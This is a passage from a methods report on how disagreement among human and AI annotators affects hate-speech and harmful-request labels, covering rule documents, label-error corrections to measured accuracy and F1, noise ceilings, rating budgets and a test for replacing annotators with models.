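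The documents are an extreme form of prescriptive annotation. The harassment document is over 300 lines long, with required elements, a sequence of decisions, rulings on borderline cases and worked examples. To improve a document, the team has models from different companies label the same conversations. When the models disagree, an AI system finds the unclear passage and drafts a change, which a person accepts, edits or rejects. The team then repeats the labelling to see whether the change resolved the disagreement without causing new ones.

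Berlin and Swanda compared people and models on 392 items from HarmBench, a widely used collection of harmful requests for testing AI systems. Four people labelled every item using the full documents. The comparison covers three of these people and three models: GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1. The table shows how often each trio was not unanimous on whether the user was trying to cause or obtain harm of a given kind.

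| Non-unanimous items per 1,000 | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Non-violent crime | 301.0 | 84.2 |
| Harassment | 43.4 | 37.9 |
| Hate speech | 23.0 | 13.5 |

The sample has only 392 items, so the rates for hate speech amount to about nine disagreements among the people and five among the models. For harassment, they amount to about 17 and 15. The gap is large only for non-violent crime, with about 118 disagreements among the people and 33 among the models.

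Much of that gap may come from one misunderstanding. When a user asked how to download a copyrighted film for free, only one of the four annotators labelled the request as non-violent crime, although the document lists piracy. Berlin and Swanda count about 100 similar cases. If the annotator who flagged them was among the three in the comparison, these requests would explain most of the 118 disagreements. The annotators could have prevented the rest by briefly discussing the first few.

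The annotators may also have had reason to hesitate, because the same document treats the question "How do people pirate software?" as a request for information. That question is easy to confuse with asking how to pirate software oneself.

HarmBench sorts its requests into seven named categories, but according to Berlin and Swanda, neither its paper nor its published code defines their boundaries, so users have to infer them from the examples. HarmBench has separate categories for copyright, computer crime and chemical or biological harm, while other classification schemes put some of these under non-violent crime.

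Berlin and Swanda tested how much the definition matters by having GPT-5.4 label the requests under six definitions, including four published by other organisations. The labels under any two definitions differed for 209 to 587 requests per 1,000 for non-violent crime, but only 3 to 20 for hate speech. Promptfoo and Garak, two popular tools for testing AI systems, include HarmBench, so developers who use them may be scoring their products against boundaries that nobody has written down.

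### Why unanimous labels can still be wrong

Models trained on similar text may make the same mistake, so their agreement is evidence of reliability, not validity. In one example from Byun and colleagues, GPT and Claude both labelled an incident between two children as child abuse. The experts had labelled it as sexual harassment because their definition of child abuse required an adult perpetrator. Reviewing only the posts on which the two models disagreed would have missed this case.

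In the Cisco study, the annotators' majority answer about intent differed from the models' majority answer in 91 cases. Berlin and Swanda examined all of them and found two common mistakes by annotators. Some chose only one category when several applied. For example, two of the four did not label a request for an antisemitic note to a classmate as harassment, perhaps because they considered it hate speech. Others flagged a request because it looked dangerous, without checking the rule's conditions. Two labelled a bomb threat as harassment although it had no identifiable target.

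These explanations are plausible, but Berlin and Swanda were judging annotators against a document their own team had written. A blind label from an independent expert would have been stronger evidence.

The first version of the harassment document excluded political criticism of public figures. On HarmBench, labels based on that version missed 65% of the requests that people considered harassment. Of the 26 missed requests, 17 were for invented, defamatory claims about named politicians. All four annotators had labelled 23 of the 26 as harassment. Later versions reduced the share missed to 48%.

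Whether the people or the document were wrong depends on whether harassment should include lies about politicians. Models that follow the document exactly will agree with one another whichever answer it contains, even if it leaves something out by accident. Berlin and Swanda found such a gap when an item asked for an article claiming that the death toll of the Armenian genocide was grossly inflated. The hate speech document covered the glorification of hate but did not mention genocide denial.

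Detailed rules did reduce disagreement between models on more ordinary material, which the team tested with WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. Given a one-paragraph definition of harassment, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 Mini disagreed about the user's intent in 22.9 conversations per 1,000. With the full document they disagreed in 0.4 per 1,000, a 57-fold reduction and the largest in the study. Nearly all WildChat conversations are harmless, which keeps both rates low. Berlin and Swanda put harassment at about 9 conversations in 1,000, so two models that each flagged that many, but never the same ones, would disagree on only 18, which is still far more than 0.4.

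The three strongest models still disagreed 191 times on WildChat across the three categories. The team read a random sample of these disputes and found most of them ambiguous. Each model had cited a real passage of the document, but not the same one. In one conversation, a user wanted to build a network of remotely controlled computers "for learning", on their own equipment, and to make it as hard to detect as possible. Opus accepted the educational purpose, while the other five models in the test treated the request as an attempt at computer crime.

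The document allows requests with a plausible lawful purpose, but it does not specify how suspicious to be of someone who claims one. Berlin and Swanda conclude that a human adjudicator could settle such cases only by making their own assumption about the user. The researchers had tried to supply such an assumption by telling the models how cautiously to flag, with settings such as "HIGH" or "MODERATE", but different models applied the same setting differently.

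A majority vote would have labelled this conversation five to one and hidden the unstated assumption. An adjudicator could write that assumption down as a rule, for example that a user's claim to be learning is not enough when the user also wants to avoid detection. Another adjudicator might rule the opposite way, but annotators and models would still have a written rule to apply.

Berlin and Swanda note that the same model may label a borderline case differently on another run, but they ran each model only once per item and definition.

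### Model labels in place of human ones

Many teams want cheap labels for training a classifier and have no plans to adjudicate each one. Hakimi and colleagues compared labels from crowdworkers and GPT-5.2 for their TikTok comments. Crowdworkers labelled 5,000 comments for $416. GPT-5.2 labelled about 26,000 for $28, plus $6 for another model to find comments about immigration. Small classifiers trained on GPT-5.2's labels did better than those trained on the crowd's, even though the test labels came from the crowd.

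This result shows that a large number of cheap model labels can be more useful for training than a smaller number of human ones. It does not show that GPT-5.2 labels a given comment better than a crowd does, because the classifiers trained on its labels had 24,774 training comments and those trained on crowd labels had only 3,800. Each of those 3,800 was also labelled by a single crowdworker, whereas the test labels were majority votes from at least three.

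The advantage depended on having GPT-5.2 answer the same two questions as the crowdworkers, because the model labelled many more comments as anti-immigrant when asked only one. Qwen3.5, the other model in the study, labelled 31% of comments as anti-immigrant even with two questions, compared with about 22% for the crowdworkers. Classifiers trained on these labels too often flagged comments about border control and economic competition. The team could see this only because it had human labels for comparison.

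The choice of model can therefore change the definition that a dataset applies in practice. Oesterling and colleagues had five language models label the safety of part of BeaverTails, a dataset of prompts and AI answers. On answers about drugs and weapons, every pair of models disagreed on 10–20% of items. The models were small or fairly old, such as GPT-4o, and BeaverTails comes without detailed guidelines, so current models with a long rule document would probably agree more often. Even with such a document, though, the three newer models in the Cisco study failed to agree on 8% of HarmBench requests about non-violent crime. A team that uses model labels should record the model and instructions used.

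Bell and colleagues advise against leaving people out of toxicity annotation, because many of their clips needed discussion and knowledge of history or politics. They based this on their experience as annotators and did not test a language model on the same task. A team can now use a statistical test to check whether a particular model could replace one of its annotators.

A model that passes still has no authority over the definition. In the Cisco workflow, models produce all the final labels, but a person approves every change to the rules. With the post about spoons, a model could have supplied the first labels, flagged that the policy did not mention jokes and drafted the missing sentence, but the company would still have had to decide whether to ban the joke.

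## What disagreement does to a model's measured performance

A wrong reference label lowers the score of a model that classifies the post correctly and raises the score of one that repeats the mistake. Whether this changes which model scores highest depends mainly on whether the models make the same mistakes as the annotators.

### Label errors unrelated to the model's errors

Suppose a test has two possible labels and a written rule gives each post one correct answer. Call the model's true accuracy *a* and the share of wrong reference labels *e*. The model matches the reference label when both are right or when both are wrong, since with two labels they can only be wrong in the same way. If the two kinds of error are independent, both are right on a share *a*(1 − *e*) of posts and both are wrong on a share (1 − *a*)*e*:

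measured accuracy = *a*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *a*)*e*

With 10% of labels wrong, a model with a true accuracy of 95% scores 0.95 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.10, or 86%. A model with a true accuracy of 90% scores 82%, and a perfect model scores 90%.

The better model still comes first, but its lead has shrunk from five points to four. Independent errors in a share *e* of the labels multiply the gap between two models by 1 − 2*e*, so the order would reverse only if more than half the labels were wrong. A smaller gap is harder to distinguish from chance. With 10% of labels wrong, a researcher who tests both models on the same posts needs about 1.6 times as many posts to detect the difference with the same confidence.

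*XL-SafetyBench* (2026) tests AI models' safety and cultural sensitivity in different countries. To check how disagreement affects the models' rankings, it randomly changed verdicts on their answers in 1,000 simulations, at rates based on observed disagreement. The rankings stayed close to the original, with average correlations of 0.93 to 0.98. The paper notes that this does not rule out systematic bias.

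If researchers knew the error rate, they could work backwards from the score:

true accuracy = (measured accuracy − *e*) / (1 − 2*e*)

Researchers have to estimate the error rate of the labels by relabelling some of the posts, and the relabellers may also disagree. For *Digital Guardians* (2025), a study of hate speech detection in comments on German newspaper sites, four people who knew the guidelines relabelled 91 test comments. Each person's labels differed from the stored ones on 16 to 26 comments, and all four agreed with one another on only 51. If the new labels are correct, the stored labels have an error rate of 18% to 29%. A model with a measured accuracy of 70% could then have a true accuracy of 81% at the lower error rate or 97% at the higher one.

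### Errors that the model shares with the crowd

A model's errors are often not independent of the errors in the test labels. If a model learns from labels by the same kind of crowd that labelled the test, it may learn their mistakes too. Most of Davidson and colleagues' workers labelled a tweet protesting against a racist team name as hate speech. A model trained on such labels may do the same with similar tweets, and its answers will score as correct on the test.

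A more general formula covers shared mistakes. If *s* is the share of posts on which the model and the reference label are both wrong, then:

measured accuracy = *a* − *e* + 2*s*

The table applies it to four models, again with 10% of labels wrong.

| Model | True accuracy | Model and label both wrong | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors independent of the crowd's | 95% | 0.5% | 86% |
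| Errors independent of the crowd's | 90% | 1% | 82% |
| Shares three in ten of its errors with the crowd | 90% | 3% | 86% |
| Makes exactly the crowd's mistakes | 90% | 10% | 100% |

The model that makes the same mistakes as the crowd gets a perfect score and outscores a more accurate model. Sharing only some of the crowd's mistakes also raises a model's score. The third model is wrong twice as often as the first, but it gets the same score because 30% of its errors match the crowd's.

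The model and the crowd are likely to get some of the same posts wrong even if the model never saw the crowd's labels, because sarcasm and unfamiliar slang are hard for both. *Noisy Early Stopping for Noisy Labels* (2024) proves that the simple formula needs a correction when the rate of wrong labels and the model's accuracy vary together from item to item. Suppose half the posts are easy, and both the crowd and the model get all of them right. On the other half, 20% of the crowd's labels are wrong and the model is right 90% of the time. The model's true accuracy is 95% and 10% of all labels are wrong, as before, but its measured accuracy is now 87%.

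A very high score can show that a model has reproduced errors in the labels. If 10% of the labels are wrong, a model that agrees with 93% of them overall must have repeated the wrong label on at least 3% of the posts.

The clearest evidence that correcting labels can change a ranking comes from image tests. *RePOPE* (2025) corrected the labels of a test that asks models whether a particular object is in a picture, and removed the ambiguous questions. Some of the models with the best F1 scores on the old labels, including two versions of InternVL2.5, fell to the bottom of the ranking. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) gradually removed correctly labelled images from two tests to raise the share of mislabelled ones. When errors were common, the model that scored best on the original labels was less likely to be the best on the corrected labels.

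For hate speech, *Understanding and Tackling Label Errors in Individual-Level Nature Language Understanding* (2025) relabelled posts using other posts by the same user as context. GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Phi-4 had accuracies of only 46%, 38% and 36% against the original labels, and all three scored higher against the new ones. Part of their apparently poor performance may therefore have come from labels that annotators had given without enough context.

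### When hateful posts are rare

When few posts are hateful, accuracy shows little of the effect that labelling errors have on a model's measured performance. Suppose 100 of 2,000 test posts are hateful, and crowdworkers miss 20% of these and wrongly flag 5% of the rest.

| | Crowd label "hateful" | Crowd label "not hateful" |
|---|---|---|
| Really hateful | 80 | 20 |
| Really not hateful | 95 | 1,805 |

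A perfect model flags the 100 hateful posts. The crowd labelled 80 of them hateful, so the model's measured precision is 80%. The crowd labelled 175 posts hateful in total, so the model's measured recall is 80 out of 175, or 46%, and its F1 score is 0.58. Measured accuracy is still 94%, because most posts are harmless and the crowd labelled most of those correctly.

An error rate of 5% on harmless posts is plausible, at least for individual crowdworkers. In *"You" Is Not Toxic*, Yue and Vance (2026) studied 1.25 million comments from news sites, 7.6% of which the crowd had labelled toxic. They compared single raters with the majority of the other raters. Among comments that were not toxic, single raters flagged 6% of those without the word "you" and 10% of those with four or more uses of second-person words. A majority vote removes many such errors.

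Mistakes that a model shares with the crowd can also reverse the ranking of models by F1 score. The second model in this table finds 90 of the 100 hateful posts and wrongly flags 95 others, and its errors are independent of the crowd's.

| Model | True F1 | Measured F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 1.00 | 0.58 |
| Finds 90 hateful posts, wrongly flags 95 others | 0.63 | 0.43 |
| Makes exactly the crowd's mistakes | 0.58 | 1.00 |

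The result also depends on prevalence. If half the posts were hateful and the crowd made errors at the same rates, a perfect model would get an F1 of 0.86. At the 0.29% that Tonneau and colleagues found in ordinary tweets, it would get 0.08, because nearly all the posts the crowd labelled hateful would be harmless. Low scores for a rare class, such as the 0.44 precision of Davidson and colleagues' classifier on hate speech, may therefore come partly from the labels. F1 scores from datasets with different prevalence are not comparable, even if the crowds were equally accurate.

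### When there is no single right answer

So far, this report has assumed that each post has a correct label, which the crowd sometimes misses. If researchers instead ask annotators for their own judgment, a model can score below 100% even when neither the model nor the annotators have made a mistake.

Suppose people split 95 to 5 on 60% of posts, 75 to 25 on another 30%, and 55 to 45 on the remaining 10%. A model that has to give each post one label does best by choosing the more popular one every time. Its chance of matching a randomly chosen person is then:

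0.60 × 0.95 + 0.30 × 0.75 + 0.10 × 0.55 = 0.85

This 85% is the noise ceiling for that comparison. If the shortfall came from label errors, a team could raise a perfect model's score to 100% by correcting them. These labels contain no errors to correct, and an expert's label would also match a randomly chosen person's at most 85% of the time. To raise the ceiling, researchers have to change the task, either by giving annotators a rule that decides the label for more posts or by having the model predict each person's label instead of one label for everyone.

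The same model has different ceilings depending on what the researchers compare it with.

| Comparison | Expected agreement |
|---|---|
| Most popular label and the majority of the whole population | 100% |
| Most popular label and a majority vote of three random people | 91% |
| Most popular label and one random person | 85% |
| One random person and another | 78% |

The second row is closest to an ordinary crowdsourced test. A model has no information about which three people voted on a post, so even one with perfect knowledge of public opinion would score only about 91%. This limit probably explains part of the accuracy gap between unanimous and disputed HateXplain posts that Muhumuza and colleagues reported. The last row shows that a model scoring 80% against individuals matches people slightly more often than they match one another, although it seems to fail on one post in five.

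Researchers usually have to estimate the ceiling from a few votes per post, which makes it look too high. Three people can only split 3–0 or 2–1, so a post that would divide a large group 55–45 always shows a majority of at least 67%. In this example, averaging the winning label's share of three votes would give a ceiling of about 89%. *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (2026) addresses this problem for emotion labels.

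### Comparing a model with each person's settled view

Some of the disagreement in a 75–25 split may come from people who would give another answer on another day. Gordon, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *The Disagreement Deconvolution*, tried to remove this inconsistency before measuring how many people would agree with a model. They defined a person's "primary label" as the one that person would choose most often if they labelled the same item many times. They tested the method on the Jigsaw news-site comments, because some people had labelled the same comment more than once. It works as follows:

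1. Measure how often people contradict themselves. On comments that 55–60% of annotators had called toxic, people who saw the same comment twice changed their answer 29.1% of the time.
2. Estimate how often a single answer differs from the person's primary label. If that chance is *p*, two answers conflict when exactly one of them is a slip, which happens 2*p*(1 − *p*) of the time. For a rate of 29.1%, *p* is about 17.6%.
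3. Remove the estimated slips from the vote. With two labels, the corrected share is (observed share − *p*) / (1 − 2*p*), or zero if this is negative. A vote of six to four becomes roughly 65% to 35%.
4. Draw ten labels for each comment according to the corrected shares, and compare the model's single prediction with each of them.

Step 3 uses the same calculation that recovers true accuracy from measured accuracy, but corrects for people's slips instead of label errors. It increases the majority's share of the vote. If one person in ten disagrees and slips are at least that common, the corrected vote is unanimous.

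The main result is for a hypothetical model that always predicts the majority label, which the team calls an oracle. The table also includes a real neural network based on a popular design from a public competition on the dataset. ROC AUC is the chance that a model scores a random toxic comment higher than a random harmless one, with ties counting as half, so guessing would score about 0.5.

| | ROC AUC | Precision | Recall |
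|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle, against majority labels | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Oracle, against individual votes as given | 0.697 | 0.710 | 0.413 |
| Oracle, against votes with slips removed | 0.734 | 0.774 | 0.494 |
| Real model, against majority labels | 0.973 | 0.527 | 0.827 |
| Real model, against votes with slips removed | 0.726 | 0.514 | 0.499 |

Gordon and colleagues summarise the result as a correction from 0.95 to 0.73, but 0.95 is the ordinary score of the best published model at the time, and 0.73 is the oracle's corrected score. Comparing the real model's ordinary and corrected scores directly shows a drop of about the same size, from 0.973 to 0.726.

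They also describe the oracle's scores as the highest that any classifier could achieve. That is true of accuracy, since no single label can match more people's judgements than the most common one, but not of the other measures. A model can raise its recall by flagging more comments, and the real model's recall was slightly above the oracle's. ROC AUC is higher when a model ranks a comment that 45% of people find toxic above one that 5% do, but the oracle labels both "not toxic". A model that predicted the share of people who find each comment toxic could therefore beat the oracle's ROC AUC of 0.734.

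The size of the correction depends on the estimate of people's slips. Many datasets contain no repeated labels, so the team also tried estimating slips from patterns in who agrees with whom, much as a film site predicts ratings. On the Jigsaw data, this gave an oracle ROC AUC of 0.806 instead of 0.734. To check the main method, they took 577 comments that at least one person had labelled three or more times and treated each person's most frequent answer as their primary label. The correction closed 27% of the gap between measured accuracy and the accuracy calculated with those primary labels, and 36% of the equivalent gap in ROC AUC.

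The comparison with other tasks is more persuasive. An oracle's corrected accuracy was 99.7% for choosing the meaning of an ambiguous word and 91.1% for naming the object in a small photograph, but 79.5% for rating adult content on websites and 62.6% for judging the credibility of articles.

The study is from 2021, and its model and the competition's best scores are now out of date. But the limit comes from the annotators' votes, so a current model that gives one label per comment would face the same limit on the same data. The score also counts every annotator equally, and Gordon and colleagues warn that a developer can raise it most easily by satisfying the majority group.

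### How many ratings a test needs

*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) reports simulations of decisions to allow or suppress an item. For 30% of items, the decision based on one person's rating differed from the decision based on the whole population's ratings.

Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024), in *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, asked how much data researchers need to show that one model is better than another. No existing dataset had enough ratings to answer this directly, so they fitted a simulation to real datasets, including Kumar and colleagues' toxicity ratings and Leonardelli and colleagues' offensive tweets. They used it to generate human ratings, answers from an ideal model that followed the same pattern as the human ratings, and answers from a slightly distorted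 copy of that model. They then checked whether a statistical test could tell the two models apart.

With 1,000 items, detecting the difference between the models using mean absolute error took at least 25 ratings per item, or at least 25,000 human ratings for one test set. Mean absolute error is the distance between a model's average answer and the average human rating for each item, averaged over all items. Researchers would need more ratings if the models were closer in quality.

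How many ratings each item needs depends on the score. Under mean absolute error, every shift in an item's average rating changes the result, so extra ratings per item help a lot. Another score counts the items on which one model came closer to the human average than the other. If the first model is off by 0.10 and the second by 0.12, a small shift in the ratings often doesn't change which model is closer. In the simulations, adding items helped that score more than adding ratings.

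Homan and colleagues treated every rating as independent, but in real datasets one lenient person may rate dozens of items, and their leniency affects all of them. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, accounted for this using DICES-350, a set of 350 chatbot conversations that 123 people had each rated for safety. One simulation drew raters separately for every conversation, and the other kept the same raters across all conversations. They compared two models, the weaker of which had 30% of its answers randomly altered.

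The table shows the smallest total number of ratings that gave a statistically significant difference, and the number of raters per conversation that worked best with that total.

| Score | Raters drawn separately | Same raters throughout |
|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute error | 1,000 ratings, 40 per conversation | 1,000 ratings, 100 per conversation |
| Jensen–Shannon distance | 1,000 ratings, 40 per conversation | 1,000 ratings, 100 per conversation |
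| Accuracy | 5,000 ratings, 40 per conversation | 5,000 ratings, 40 per conversation |

Jensen–Shannon distance measures how far apart two distributions of answers are. Modelling individual raters' behaviour raised the best number from 40 to 100 for both scores based on distributions, but left it at 40 for accuracy, which uses only the most common answer. Ignoring who gave which rating also made the difference in accuracy look more certain than it was. With 5,000 ratings, the p-value (the chance of so large a difference between equally good models) was 0.019 when raters were drawn separately and 0.045 when they stayed the same.

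The figure of 100 ratings per conversation is not a general recommendation, because it was the highest number that Pandita and colleagues tried and the best number could be higher. At that rate, 1,000 ratings also cover only ten conversations, which may be enough to separate two models statistically but cannot represent everything that users discuss with a chatbot. When the weaker model had only 20% of its answers altered, accuracy did not separate the models even with 50,000 ratings from the same raters.

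On Kumar and colleagues' toxicity comments, the best number of raters per comment for mean absolute error rose from 9 to 20 when the simulation kept track of which groups had rated the same batch. Each comment had only five ratings, so the simulation reused them to imitate a larger group. For accuracy, one rater per comment worked best whether or not the simulation tracked these groups, which leaves the rest of the budget for more comments. On both datasets, scoring a model against the distribution of views takes more raters per item than scoring it against the most common answer.

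### Testing whether a model can replace an annotator

Researchers increasingly use language models as judges, for example to decide whether a chatbot's answer is toxic. They usually check such a judge by comparing it with majority labels, but a score of 80% is hard to interpret unless they know how well a person would have done. *AltRA-Test* (2026) makes that comparison directly. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *AltRA-Test*, start from items that at least three people have labelled, who need not be the same people for every item. The test has five steps:

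1. Draw a random sample of the items, allowing repeats, and pick three human labels for each.
2. Calculate Krippendorff's alpha for these labels.
3. Replace one of the three labels on each item with the model's label, and calculate alpha again.
4. Allow a small loss, equal to 10% of the human disagreement (1 − alpha). If human alpha is 0.50, the mixed group's alpha must be above 0.45.
5. Repeat this several hundred times. The model passes if the mixed group meets the requirement in at least 95% of the repetitions.

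About 100 items were often enough. On a set of photographs with known correct labels, 9 combinations of model and prompt were at least as accurate as people, and 8 of those passed. None of the 36 less accurate combinations did.

Across 20 datasets and 18 models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Terra, models passed in 35% of cases with one standard prompt and in 47% with the best prompt for each model. Every model passed on one dataset of restaurant reviews, but none passed on Measuring Hate Speech. On a dataset about abuse directed at chatbots, alpha was 0.73 with labels from Gemini 3.1 Pro swapped in and 0.72 for people alone. A good result on one kind of harmful language therefore does not mean that a model can replace annotators on another.

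The test means little when annotators barely agree. In simulations, a model that answered at random began to pass once the annotators' alpha fell below 0.1, so Omar and colleagues recommend using the test only if alpha is at least 0.2. The labels for reclaimed slurs in *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* would mostly fall below that threshold.

A model can also pass by agreeing with the largest group of annotators. Four models passed on DICES-350 when the test drew from all the raters. When Omar and colleagues required a pass within each of 13 demographic groups, three failed among Latinx raters and only Gemma 3 12B passed. They suggest this stricter version for studies meant to represent several groups. For studies of how much people differ, they offer a version that also fails a model if it makes the labels agree too much.

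None of these versions can detect mistakes that the model shares with the human annotators. Good overall agreement also does not guarantee that a model's labels lead to the right conclusion. Yue and Vance found that Claude Haiku 5.5 often mistook direct address for toxicity. Among comments that the crowd considered harmless, it flagged 12% of those without "you" and 51% of those with four or more second-person words. Deeper replies address other people more often, so toxicity rose by 0.93 percentage points with each level of reply in Haiku's labels, although it fell slightly in the crowd's.

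When Yue and Vance had each model flag as many comments as the crowd did, a version of Haiku agreed with the crowd better than Gemma did (a kappa of 0.31 compared with 0.26). Even so, Haiku's labels showed toxicity rising with depth, while the crowd's and Gemma's labels showed it falling. Yue and Vance recommend having people label a carefully chosen random sample and using those labels to correct the model's result. In their simulations, 1,000 human labels were enough to rule out the rise that Haiku's labels had shown.

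### Which score to use

If annotators applied a written rule, the reference should be the correct label under that rule, and accuracy, precision, recall and F1 are suitable scores. When hate speech is rare in the data, precision and recall for the hateful class are more informative than overall accuracy. Disputed labels need adjudication before scoring, because giving a model partial credit for matching an annotator who misread the rule would make the score less valid.

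If annotators gave their own views, a model should not be scored against a single correct label. Suppose 60% of people call a post hateful. One model predicts that 55% will, and another predicts 99%. Both predictions count as "hateful", so the two models get the same accuracy. The first model's mean absolute error is 5 percentage points, and the second's is 39. Jensen–Shannon distance also compares the predicted shares with the real ones, and works for more than two labels.

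These scores also have a noise ceiling, because soft labels from a few people are imprecise. If five people vote on that post, a model that correctly predicts 60% will still differ from their vote by about 17 points on average. This imprecision probably accounts for part of the winning team's 21-point error on the irony data in the 2025 Learning with Disagreements competition.

Many annotation tasks force people to choose one answer even when they would accept two, and this can also change which model looks best. Guerdan and colleagues compared five older language models as toxicity judges on news-site comments. Claude 3.5 Sonnet agreed best with the majority labels. The researchers then assumed that 30% of those who had not chosen "toxic" would also have accepted it as a reasonable answer. Under that assumption, Sonnet's decisions to keep or remove comments matched people's on 55% of comments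 and Mistral Small's on 84%, so choosing the judge by agreement with majority labels had picked one that did 34% worse than the best.

Assuming no annotator would have accepted a second answer, the figures were 61% for Sonnet and 6% for Mistral Small. Researchers cannot tell from the stored labels which assumption is closer to the truth. They can avoid this problem by letting annotators select every answer they consider reasonable, or by adding an option such as "maybe".

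A moderation system has to keep or remove each post, even if its designers want to respect a range of views. The useful score for that decision is the share of people who would agree with it, reported next to the noise ceiling. If that share averages 80% and the ceiling is 85%, a better model would add little. If 80% is not good enough, the designers need to change the decision itself, for example by showing a warning on contested posts instead of removing them.
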